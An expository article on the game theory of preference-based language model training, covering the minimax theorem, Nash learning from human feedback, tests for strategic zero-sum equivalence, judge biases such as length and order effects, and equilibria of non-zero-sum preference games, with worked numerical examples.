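# Equilibria of non-zero-sum preference games in language model training

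## Preference games and the minimax theorem

A preference game is a way of training language models by competition. Two or more models answer the same prompt, a judge (a person, or a model that stands in for people) compares the answers, and training makes each model more likely to give the kind of answer the judge prefers. How well one model does depends on what the others produce, so game theory applies. The best-understood case has two models and one judge, so that one model's gain is exactly the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, published in 1928, guarantees a stable outcome for such games, and simple training rules approach it. The theorem no longer applies when the payoffs don't sum to zero, as can happen with separate judges, more than two models, or ties in which no model is rewarded. The central question about non-zero-sum preference games is which of the theorem's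 guarantees still hold.

### Policies, preferences and rewards

A *policy* is a language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, write this probability as a product with one factor for each token, the word fragment a model emits at each step:

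π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

In the games below, a whole response counts as a single move, regardless of this inner structure. Capping response length makes the number of possible moves finite, though enormous.

A *preference model* gives the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) that the judge prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. The win rate of policy π against policy π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the average of this probability over prompts and over the responses that the two policies produce.

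Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a model to people's preferences, takes a narrower view of the judge. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a score, or reward, r(x, y), and only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / [exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)]

Developers estimate the scores from recorded comparisons and then train the policy to maximize

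average reward − τ · KL(π, μ), where KL(π, μ) is the average of log [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π.

The second term is *KL regularization*. Here μ is a fixed reference model, typically the model before this stage of training, and the penalty grows as π puts more probability on responses that μ rarely gives. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. One reason to keep π close to μ is that learned scores and preferences are most accurate near the responses that someone compared. The best policy under this objective is proportional to μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ), so as τ shrinks, the policy concentrates on whichever response has the highest score.

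A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.8, B to C with probability 0.7, and C to A with probability 0.6. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest score and B and C equal lower scores. It predicts that A beats C 60 percent of the time, when in fact C beats A 60 percent of the time. A policy that maximizes this score answers A nearly always and usually loses to C. If the data instead compare C with A four times as often as each other pair, C gets the highest score, and the resulting policy loses to B 70 percent of the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) show in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that, in general, a fitted reward depends on which responses were compared in the data, whereas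 a perfectly fitted preference model does not.

Cycles do not require confused judges. If a third of the population ranks three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the last third C, A, B, then each response beats the next with probability 2/3, although every individual is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, some reward function reproduces all the majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. In their simulation about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce one. With three or more labelers who draw their rankings at random, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. That result is about randomly drawn rankings, so it does not say how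 often real prompts produce cycles. (The 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 cycle is in fact too strong to come from consistent rankings. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the probabilities could add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.1. A learned preference model is under no such constraint.)

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed to drop the score and train against the preference model itself. In their method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, two policies π and π′ answer the same prompts. The first receives P(π ≻ π′) and the second P(π′ ≻ π). The preference model satisfies P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x), so the two payoffs always sum to one. Subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing anybody's best move. The goal is a policy whose worst-case win rate is as high as possible:

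max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The solution is older than language models. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) traces it through the literature on voting and on learning from comparisons, where it is called the *minimax winner* or the *von Neumann winner*.

KL regularization carries over to the game. Munos and colleagues define

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

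Each policy's payoff subtracts a penalty for its own distance from the reference model and adds its opponent's penalty. The penalties therefore cancel when the two payoffs are summed, so the regularized game is also constant-sum.

Munos and colleagues tested the method by training models to summarize text against different opponents and having PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compare the results. A model trained only against the fixed starting model won 15 percent of comparisons with an RLHF baseline. One trained against its own current version won 49 percent, and one trained against a blend of the two, with a weight of one eighth on the starting model, won 60 percent. Training against an opponent that changed evidently helped in this setup. The results are weaker evidence that the method beats RLHF, because the baseline learned from a reward model rather than a preference model and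 nobody tuned the settings closely. Munos and colleagues do not claim from them that it does.

### The minimax theorem

Let two players each choose a probability distribution over a finite set of moves, and let f(π, π′) be the expected payoff that the first player maximizes and the second minimizes. Von Neumann's theorem states that

max over π of min over π′ of f(π, π′) = min over π′ of max over π of f(π, π′)

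On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the second replies to it; on the right, the order is reversed. Committing first is never an advantage, so the left side is at most the right side for any function. The theorem establishes that committing first is no disadvantage either, as long as players can randomize. In the cycle above, a player who must commit to one response can guarantee a win rate of only 0.4 (by choosing A, to which the opponent replies with C), while a player who replies to a single response can always get at least 0.6. When players can randomize, both win rates become 0.5.

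This version covers the plain win rate, which is linear in each policy, but not the regularized one, because the KL penalty is not linear. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) proves a more general version for any compact convex sets of choices. It requires only that the payoff be quasi-concave in the maximizer's choice and quasi-convex in the minimizer's, with a mild continuity condition on each side. (A function is quasi-concave if the choices that achieve at least a given payoff always form a convex set, and quasi-convex if the same holds for "at most".) Concave-convex payoffs are a special case, and they include the regularized payoff because −τ · KL(π, μ) is concave in π and +τ · KL(π′, μ) is convex in π′.

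The minimax theorem can fail when the payoff is not concave in the maximizer's variable. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives the example of a minimizer who picks x and a maximizer who picks y, both between −1 and 1, with payoff (x − y)², which is convex in both variables. If x goes first the payoff is at least 1, if y goes first it is 0, and no stable pair exists. The same problem can arise in training, because the theorems are about probability distributions over responses, whereas training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the win rate is generally not a concave function of those weights. The minimax theorem therefore describes what training aims for, but does not guarantee that a given network will reach it.

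For a preference game with two policies and one judge, the minimax theorem and its standard consequences give five results. When the payoffs no longer sum to zero, some of these results can hold while others fail.

1. An equilibrium exists. There is a *saddle point*, a pair of policies at which neither side can improve its result alone.
2. The game has a single value. If there are several equilibria, all of them pay the same. In a preference game the value is 1/2, because swapping the players turns the max-min into one minus the min-max, and the two can be equal only at one half.
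3. Equilibrium policies are interchangeable. Take one player's policy from one equilibrium and the other player's from another, and the pair is again an equilibrium. If two paraphrases tie with each other and beat everything else, for instance, each player can mix them in any proportion without asking what the other does.
4. A player can choose its policy without predicting the opponent. An equilibrium policy secures the value of the game against every opponent, including one that knows the policy in advance.
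5. Averages of no-regret play converge. Two players who learn from repeated play by suitable rules end up, on average, at an equilibrium.

The last item needs some unpacking. A player's *regret* after T rounds is the total payoff it would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight, minus what it did earn. *No-regret learning* means any updating rule that drives regret per round toward zero against every sequence of opponents. A standard example is multiplicative weights, which Wu and colleagues use in the form

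πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x))

After each round, responses that beat the current policy more often gain probability at the expense of the rest, at a rate set by η. Because the game is symmetric, it is enough to train one model against a copy of itself, and the reward for a response is its win rate against the model's current responses. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that any no-regret algorithm can replace multiplicative weights.

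The averages converge because each player's regret per round goes to zero as play continues. Suppose both players have regret of at most ε per round, and let v be the first player's average payoff. The first player did within ε of the best reply to the opponent's average policy, so v is at least the min-max minus ε. Similarly, the second player's regret bound implies that v is at most the max-min plus ε. The two sides of von Neumann's equation therefore differ by at most 2ε, and since ε can be made arbitrarily small, they must be equal. This argument proves the theorem as well as the convergence. *Approximate Convex Optimization by Online Game Playing* credits Freund and Schapire with the algorithmic proof of von Neumann's version and extends it to convex-concave payoffs, where earlier proofs had relied on fixed-point theorems.

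Wu and colleagues prove that with multiplicative weights, the distance from equilibrium after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the model fits each update exactly. At that rate, reducing the distance tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

The guarantee covers the average of past policies, not the current one. Orabona illustrates the difference with the payoff (x − 5)(y − 5), where x and y lie between −10 and 10 and the only saddle point is (5, 5). With gradient steps of size 1/√t, the running averages approach that point, but the current pair never converges. Playing the average policy is inconvenient for language models because the developer has to keep every past version of the model and pick one at random for each response, so Munos and colleagues designed an algorithm whose latest policy converges without averaging.

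### Nash equilibrium and the Nash gap

A saddle point is a special case of a more general idea that makes sense for any number of players and any payoffs. Let player i choose policy πᵢ and receive Uᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), and write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everybody else. As Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, state it, the policies π₁⋆, …, πₙ⋆ form a *Nash equilibrium* if, for every player i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

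Uᵢ(πᵢ⋆, π₋ᵢ⋆) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ⋆)

No player gains by changing only its own policy. The equilibrium is *symmetric* if all players use the same one. To measure how far a set of policies is from this condition, add up what each player could gain by deviating alone:

Nash gap = sum over i of [max over πᵢ′ of Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)]

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. When two players' payoffs sum to a constant, their current payoffs cancel in the sum, leaving the best payoff the first player could get against π₂ minus the lowest payoff the second player could force on π₁. This is the *duality gap* of optimization theory, which the 1/√T result bounds. When a policy π plays a copy of itself in a preference game, the gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate against π exceeds one half.

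### The cycle worked out

In the cycle of A, B and C, suppose an opponent plays the three responses with probabilities a, b and c. Against this mix, A's win rate exceeds one half by 0.3b − 0.1c, B's by 0.2c − 0.3a, and C's by 0.1a − 0.2b. At equilibrium none of these margins can be positive, because that response would then beat the mix more than half the time. In a three-way cycle, this forces all three margins to be zero, so c = 3b and a = 2b. Since the probabilities add up to one, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

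| Response | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Against the equilibrium mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

C gets the largest share even though A has the best average record, because A gains a lot against B and loses only a little against C. The mix has to contain three times as much C as B to keep A from beating it.

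The last column also shows why the equilibrium wins at least half the time against any policy. Every opposing policy is a mixture of A, B and C, each of which wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium, so the mixture does too. If we added a response D that loses to each of the others 90 percent of the time, the equilibrium would stay the same, and opponents who sometimes answered D would win less than half the time. The same guarantee holds for any symmetric equilibrium π⋆, because no policy does better against π⋆ than π⋆ does against itself, and every policy wins half the time against itself.

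Other policies in this game are exploitable, and the Nash gap measures by how much. Two copies of a model that always answers A have a gap of 0.2, since C beats A 60 percent of the time. If both copies instead choose uniformly among the three responses, the gap falls to about 0.13, because A wins 57 percent of the time against that mix.

Regularization changes the numbers and also the guarantee. With a uniform reference model and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium of the regularized game plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.20 and 0.37. Munos and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists and is unique. But it secures one half only after the penalties are counted. In terms of the plain win rate, the promise is

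P(π⋆ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 + τ · [KL(π⋆, μ) − KL(π, μ)]

so a policy that strays further from the reference model than π⋆ does may beat it. Here a model that always answers A wins about 52 percent of the time.

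## When a preference game is not zero-sum

Some games that are not zero-sum have the same best replies as a zero-sum game. Suppose a developer takes a zero-sum preference game and penalizes each model for the length of its own answers. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the total payoff falls when either model's answers get longer. Adding the opponent's penalty to each model's payoff would make the game zero-sum again. This would not change either model's best replies, because a model's policy does not affect its opponent's penalty. A short calculation can distinguish games like this from those with no zero-sum equivalent.

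### A test for strategic equivalence

Let two players choose policies π₁ and π₂, and suppose that their payoffs have the form

u₁ = f(π₁, π₂) + g₁(π₁) + h₁(π₂)

u₂ = −f(π₁, π₂) + g₂(π₂) + h₂(π₁)

The function f is the contest between the players, each g depends only on a player's own policy, and each h only on the opponent's. Compare this with the zero-sum game in which the second player receives −F and the first receives

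F = f(π₁, π₂) + g₁(π₁) − g₂(π₂)

Subtracting one game from the other gives

u₁ − F = h₁(π₂) + g₂(π₂)

u₂ − (−F) = h₂(π₁) + g₁(π₁)

The first difference does not depend on π₁, so when the first player switches policies, u₁ and F change by the same amount. The same holds for the second player. Both games therefore have the same best responses, the same Nash equilibria, and the same Nash gap, since the gap is the sum of the players' gains from deviating. The argument does not require the functions to be linear, so it also covers KL penalties.

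There is no need to search for f. When the two payoffs have this form, f cancels from their sum, which leaves one function of π₁ plus one function of π₂. Conversely, if u₁ + u₂ = a(π₁) + b(π₂), the payoffs have the required form with f = u₁, g₂ = b and h₂ = a. So the test is whether the total payoff splits into a separate part for each policy. In terms of single responses, the total S must satisfy

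S(y, y′) + S(z, z′) = S(y, z′) + S(z, y′)

for all responses y and z of the first player and y′ and z′ of the second. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call games that pass "zero-sum equivalent" and prove a version of the test for any number of players.

*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978), which introduced the term, covers a slightly wider class, because multiplying one player's payoff by a positive number does not change its best responses either. If the first model earns two points for a win and the second earns one, the total is 1 + P(π₁ ≻ π₂), which in general does not split, but both models have the same best responses as when each earns one point. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (Heyman and Gupta, 2019) restates the theorem behind this. Each player ranks its policies identically in two finite two-player games, against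 every opponent, exactly when rescaling the payoffs and adding terms that only the opponent controls turns one game into the other. A game is therefore strategically zero-sum if u₁ + γu₂ splits for some positive γ, as it does in the example with γ = 2.

Failing the test for every γ is strong evidence that a game really departs from zero-sum, but it doesn't prove that the game's best responses differ from those of every zero-sum game. If each player has one response that is strictly best whatever the opponent does, some zero-sum game has the same best responses, however the totals vary.

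In self-play, both players face the same payoff rule. Write U(y, z) for what a player earns by answering y when its opponent answers z. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that the test then reduces to

U(y, z) + U(z, y) = U(y, y) + U(z, z) for every pair of responses

Rescaling cannot rescue a symmetric game that fails, because a weight γ just multiplies both sides by 1 + γ.

### Penalties that leave the equilibrium alone

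Suppose each policy pays only for its own distance from the reference model:

u₁ = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − τ · KL(π₁, μ)

u₂ = P(π₂ ≻ π₁) − τ · KL(π₂, μ)

In the cycle of A, B and C from the previous section, with a uniform reference model and τ = 0.1, the total payoff is 1 if both policies stay uniform and about 0.78 if both always answer A. The total varies, so the game is not zero-sum, but it is equivalent to a zero-sum game because the total is one minus a separate penalty for each policy. That equivalent game is the regularized game of Munos and colleagues, which adds the opponent's penalty to each player's payoff. Players can't change the added term through their own choice of policy, so the equilibrium is the same in both games.

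Contests in economics have this structure: each competitor's payoff is its chance of winning a prize minus the cost of its own effort. Hwang and Rey-Bellet use contests as a leading example of zero-sum equivalent games. Competitors bear the cost of their effort even when they lose, so together they can waste a great deal, but the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one.

If the policies have different penalty weights τ₁ and τ₂, or even different reference models, the sum of their payoffs still splits into one term per policy, but the game is no longer symmetric. In the same cycle, suppose the second policy's penalty is so heavy that it stays at the uniform reference, while the first has τ₁ = 0.1. The first then plays A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 and wins 52 percent of comparisons. The equilibrium is still a saddle point of a zero-sum game, but the two policies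 are no longer the same.

Developers have reason to penalize length, because language models used as judges can favor longer answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four language models judged summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74 percent of the decided comparisons, but only 57 percent when every summary was held to about a tenth of its article's length. This bias does not make the game non-zero-sum, because one model still gains exactly what the other loses. A penalty of λ per token on each model's own answer changes the total payoff, but the game remains equivalent to a zero-sum one because the total splits into a separate term for each model. A penalty for being longer than the opponent can break this equivalence. If it is only subtracted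 from the longer side's payoff, the total depends on the gap between the two lengths, which cannot be split this way. If the same amount is added to the shorter side's payoff, the penalty cancels out of the total.

### Departures that change the game

The clearest real departure comes from giving each player its own judge, as in some games between an attacker and a defender. Let the first player earn its win rate under preference model P₁ and the second its win rate under P₂. The total is

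u₁ + u₂ = 1 + P₁(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P₂(π₁ ≻ π₂)

A game whose judges disagree can still have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. This happens if there is a score c such that P₁(y ≻ y′) − P₂(y ≻ y′) = c(y) − c(y′), because the players' total payoff then splits into a term that depends only on y and a term that depends only on y′. For example, the two judges' probabilities might match except that one judge gives polite answers a fixed bonus over impolite ones. With only two possible responses, every disagreement has this form. With more, it is a special case, even if we allow one player's payoff to be rescaled.

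At the opposite extreme, suppose the second judge reverses every preference of the first. Then u₂ equals u₁, so the same outcome is best for both models. In the cycle, if the first model answers A and the second answers B, each wins with probability 0.8 under its own judge. If they swap answers, each wins with probability 0.2. The sum of their win probabilities therefore ranges from 0.4 to 1.6.

A bonus that depends on both responses can also create a common interest. Suppose a developer wants variety and adds β to each model's reward whenever the two answers differ. The two rewards then sum to 1 + 2β for different answers and 1 for identical ones, so the game fails the symmetric test for any nonzero β. Rewarding each model for the entropy of its own policy (how widely it spreads its answers) also encourages variety, but it doesn't create a common interest because each model's bonus depends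 only on its own policy.

A subtler cause is order bias, the tendency of language-model judges to change which answer they prefer when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, judges forced to choose picked the same position both times, and so reversed their preference, for 24 to 53 percent of pairs. The favored position was usually the one next to the article, so it changed with the layout of the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar spread on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the order did not switch the verdict to the other position for 25 percent of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44 percent with a small Qwen model and 76 percent with Llama3-8B. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

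Whether this bias affects the sum depends on how the developer computes the payoffs. If a single verdict settles both, they add to one however biased the judge is. The trouble starts when each model's payoff comes from a separate call in which its own answer appears first. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for correcting such judges, add an order effect b to the Bradley-Terry model:

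log-odds that the judge prefers y to y′ = s(y) − s(y′) + b if y comes first, or − b if y comes second

Let b = 1. Two answers with equal scores each receive 0.73, a total of 1.46. If one answer scores two points higher than the other, they receive 0.95 and 0.27, a total of 1.22. The total therefore depends on how closely matched the answers are, and the symmetric test fails. Querying the judge in both orders and averaging the results restores a total of exactly one.

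Ties can also make the game non-zero-sum. Suppose the judge may declare a tie, and a win scores one while a loss or tie scores zero. The two players' total is then one minus the probability of a tie. Identical answers always tie, so their total is zero, and the symmetric test would require the same total for every pair of different answers. If the judge ever picks a winner, the game fails this test and is genuinely non-zero-sum.

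Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2011), in *Decompositions of two player games*, split generalized rock-paper-scissors in a way that shows how large the effect is. Let a win pay b, a loss cost a and a tie pay nothing (b is now a prize, not an order effect). The game is the sum of two parts:

- ordinary rock-paper-scissors with stakes of (b + a)/2
- a payment of (b − a)/2 to both players whenever their moves differ

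If a win scores 1 and a loss or tie scores 0, the game's zero-sum and shared parts both have size 1/2, so the players' shared interest in avoiding ties is as large as their conflict over who wins. This scoring rule can also make some learning methods cycle endlessly. Giving each player half a point for a tie removes the shared part and makes the game constant-sum.

The choice matters because there are good reasons to let judges declare ties. Zarei and colleagues found that adding an "Equal" option and a prompt to reflect on each criterion separately cut disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent in all eight settings they tried.

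The minimax theorem also does not apply when a game has three or more players, even if the payoffs add to zero. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a game, setting each policy against a population of opponents.

### Transformed preferences

A developer may also want to pay something other than the raw win probability, such as its square or its log-odds. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, studied which of these payoffs lead to sensible policies. They apply a function Ψ to each preference and solve

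max over π of min over π′ of the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ | x)), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

When Ψ(t) = t, the problem is Nash learning from human feedback without the KL penalty. When Ψ(t) = log[t/(1 − t)] and the judge follows a Bradley-Terry model, it amounts to maximizing the reward, as in RLHF. The game is zero-sum for every Ψ because the second player minimizes the first player's payoff. It is usually not symmetric, so Shi and colleagues study only the first player's equilibrium policy. They also assume that no two distinct responses tie.

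Their first criterion comes from voting theory. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. A method is *Condorcet consistent* if, whenever such a response exists, the only equilibrium policy is to give it every time. Shi and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

The condition is sufficient because the first player can secure a payoff of at least Ψ(1/2) by always giving the winner. If it ever gives anything else, an opponent who gives the winner can hold its payoff below Ψ(1/2). The condition does not require Ψ to be increasing, so a narrow win may have a higher payoff than a decisive one.

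Often there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that when labelers draw their rankings at random, the probability that one exists goes to zero as the number of responses n grows, roughly as 1/√n for three labelers. The natural generalization is the *Smith set*, the smallest nonempty set of responses that each beat every response outside it. In a three-way cycle whose members all beat everything else, the Smith set is the cycle. A method is *Smith consistent* if its equilibrium policies only ever give responses from this set. For any Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when

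Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

Raw probabilities and log-odds both qualify. Squares do not, although they are Condorcet consistent. Suppose six responses form two cycles of three. Within each cycle, every response beats the next 90 percent of the time, and every response in the first cycle beats every response in the second 55 percent of the time. The Smith set is the first cycle, but with Ψ(t) = t², the first player's equilibrium policy gives responses from the second cycle 26 percent of the time. Squaring gives the first player a higher average payoff when comparisons are lopsided: 0.36 when both players' responses come from the same cycle, but only 0.30 when the first player's response beats a weaker one 55 percent of the time. The opponent, who minimizes this payoff, therefore gives mostly second-cycle responses, and the first player does better by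 sometimes giving them too.

The practical benefit of Smith consistency depends on how common preference cycles are. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles in sets of three summaries, using only sets for which a judge's preferences stayed the same when the order of the summaries was swapped. At most 1.7 percent of these sets contained a cycle. This evidence is weak because the summaries were all close paraphrases, and in the worst settings fewer than 170 of 800 sets were consistent enough to check.

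A more demanding goal is *preference matching*. If 51 percent of people prefer one of two answers, a Condorcet-consistent method always gives that answer, and one might prefer a model that gives it 51 percent of the time. For a Bradley-Terry judge, the corresponding target is π*(y) proportional to exp r(y). Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth Ψ makes this target the unique equilibrium policy in every case. Uniqueness requires the opponent to be indifferent among all its replies. If the payoff for a pair of responses is a function f(x) of the ratio x of their target probabilities, keeping the opponent indifferent as the target varies leads to

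f(x) + x · f′(x) = constant

The solutions have the form f(x) = c/x + k. Except for the trivial case of a constant payoff, they work only if k depends on the number of possible responses, which is enormous and unknown for a language model.

The impossibility result applies to payoffs without a penalty, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether it extends to regularized games. Regularization avoids it in at least one case. With log-odds payoffs and a Bradley-Terry judge, the payoff is r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so a player's best choice doesn't depend on the opponent's policy. If the game also has a KL penalty with τ = 1 and a uniform reference model, that choice is exactly the matching policy.

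In self-play, each copy of a model typically maximizes its own payoff instead of minimizing the other's. For a preference t, one copy then receives Ψ(t) and the other Ψ(1 − t), while two identical answers earn 2Ψ(1/2) in total. By the symmetric test, this game is strategically zero-sum only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t that occurs, in which case it is constant-sum. The Smith condition uses the same equation, but Shi and colleagues did not study this game, and the match is an algebraic observation rather than part of their theorem. With squared payoffs, two identical answers earn 0.5 in total and a 90–10 comparison earns 0.82, so lopsided comparisons raise the copies' combined payoff, whichever copy wins.

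The link between Smith consistency and a constant-sum game depends on Ψ being continuous. Suppose Ψ is 1 for any preference above one half, 0 for any below, and 0.2 at exactly one half. Shi and colleagues show that payoffs of this kind are Smith consistent in the max-min problem. In self-play, however, the two players' payoffs add up to 1 when their answers differ and 0.4 when their answers are identical, so the game is not constant-sum.

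Even when a developer intends to use the raw preference as the payoff, the game may not be zero-sum, because a trained preference model only approximates the true preference. The game is zero-sum only if the model's outputs for the two orders of a pair add to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use do not guarantee this, including those used in Nash learning from human feedback and Self-Play Preference Optimization.

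## Which parts of the minimax theorem carry over

Suppose two models write an answer together. Each contributes half and chooses a short or a long style without seeing the other half. Two judges then compare the joint answer with a fixed answer to the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the probability that its own judge prefers the joint one. Model 1's judge likes brevity, model 2's judge likes detail, and both dislike halves that don't match. In each cell, model 1's payoff comes first:

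| | Model 2 short | Model 2 long |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 short | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Model 1 long | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.9 |

The total payoff is 1.5 if the halves match and 0.6 if they don't. Rescaling one model's payoff does not make the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. For any positive γ, u₁ + γu₂ sums to 1.5(1 + γ) over the two matching outcomes and to 0.6(1 + γ) over the two mismatches, and equivalence would require these sums to be equal.

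### Three equilibria

Both short is an equilibrium, because a model that switched alone would get 0.3. So is both long. To find the third, let p be the probability that model 1 writes short and q the probability that model 2 does. Model 1 then earns

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q from writing short

0.3q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 − 0.3q from writing long

For model 1, short is better when q is above 1/3 and long is better when q is below it, so randomizing is a best response only at q = 1/3. Model 2's expected payoffs are 0.3 + 0.3p for short and 0.9 − 0.6p for long, which are equal at p = 2/3. In the mixed equilibrium, model 1 therefore writes short with probability 2/3 and model 2 with probability 1/3. The halves clash with probability 5/9, and each model's expected payoff is 0.5.

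An equilibrium therefore exists, but the other consequences of the minimax theorem do not carry over. The game has no single value, since model 1 gets 0.9, 0.6 or 0.5 depending on the equilibrium. Equilibrium policies are also not interchangeable. If model 1 takes its policy from "both short" and model 2 from "both long", each model gets 0.3, less than in any equilibrium. It follows that no zero-sum game has the same best responses, because it would have the same three equilibria, and the equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable.

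No-regret play also no longer guarantees that the models' average policies form an equilibrium. Suppose the models alternate between both writing short and both writing long. Each averages 0.75, while the best fixed policy in hindsight would have earned 0.6, so neither has any regret. But their average policies, half short and half long, are not an equilibrium, because Model 1 earns 0.525 from that pair and could get 0.6 by always writing short.

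### Choosing an equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game it doesn't matter which equilibrium each player has in mind. In the joint-answer game it matters a great deal, and the models disagree about which one is best. The payoffs also give no neutral reason to pick either pure equilibrium. If we swap the two models and also swap "short" with "long", the game looks exactly the same, so a rule that treats the models alike cannot favor both short over both long. The only equilibrium such a rule can select is the mixed one, and both models do worse there than in either of the others. (A shared random signal offers a way out, which the discussion of correlated equilibria takes up.)

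In training, the starting policies may determine which equilibrium the models reach. If model 1 starts above 2/3 and model 2 above 1/3, short is the better reply for both, and any update that favors better replies pushes both further toward short. If both start below those thresholds, they move toward long. If one starts above its threshold and the other below, as when both start at one half, the updates push them in opposite directions, and the result can depend on which model learns faster. The payoffs from one training run are therefore those of one equilibrium, and a run from a different starting model could end with the payoffs reversed.

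### Security values

A player's *security value* (its max-min) is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do. If model 1 writes short with probability p, it earns 0.3 + 0.6p against a partner that always writes short and 0.6 − 0.3p against one that always writes long. The lower of these payoffs is highest at p = 1/3, where both equal 0.5, so model 1's security value is 0.5.

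This safest policy differs from model 1's policy in the mixed equilibrium, where p = 2/3. The equilibrium policy guarantees model 1 only 0.4, its payoff if model 2 always writes long. In a zero-sum game the two kinds of policy are the same, because an opponent who maximizes its own payoff also minimizes the other player's. In the joint-answer game, model 1's equilibrium probability is the one that makes model 2 indifferent between short and long. It therefore depends only on model 2's payoffs and need not maximize the payoff model 1 is guaranteed.

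The mixed equilibrium is hard to recommend because it gives each model 0.5 if the other also plays its equilibrium strategy, while the safest policy gives 0.5 whatever the other does. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) traces a long discussion of this problem. John Harsanyi called games "unprofitable" when their equilibrium payoffs are no higher than the security values, and Robert Aumann wrote of such games that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". The joint-answer game isn't unprofitable, since its two pure equilibria give payoffs of at least 0.6, but Aumann's remark applies to the mixed one.

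The models' safest policies are not stable together either. Each model gets 0.5 when both use them, but could get 0.7 by switching alone, model 1 to short and model 2 to long. If both switch, the halves always clash and each gets 0.3.

In every game, an equilibrium still gives each player at least its security value, because otherwise the player would gain by switching to its safest policy. But two players who both use their safest policies may get more than their security values, so an equilibrium can still be worse for them than mutual caution. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that mutual caution can leave both players strictly better off than every equilibrium, and that this can persist under small changes in the payoffs. This requires at least three actions for one player and two for the other, so it can't happen in the joint-answer game, which is too small. They also point out that a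 player can work out its safest policy from its own payoffs alone. With separate judges, a developer would need to know only that player's judge to find the policy.

A player also has a *min-max* value, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it replies as well as possible to their policies. For model 1 this is again 0.5, and model 2 holds it to that payoff by writing short with probability 1/3. The max-min and min-max values are equal in every finite two-player game, zero-sum or not. Both depend only on model 1's payoffs, so we can replace model 2's payoff with −u₁ and apply von Neumann's theorem to the resulting zero-sum game.

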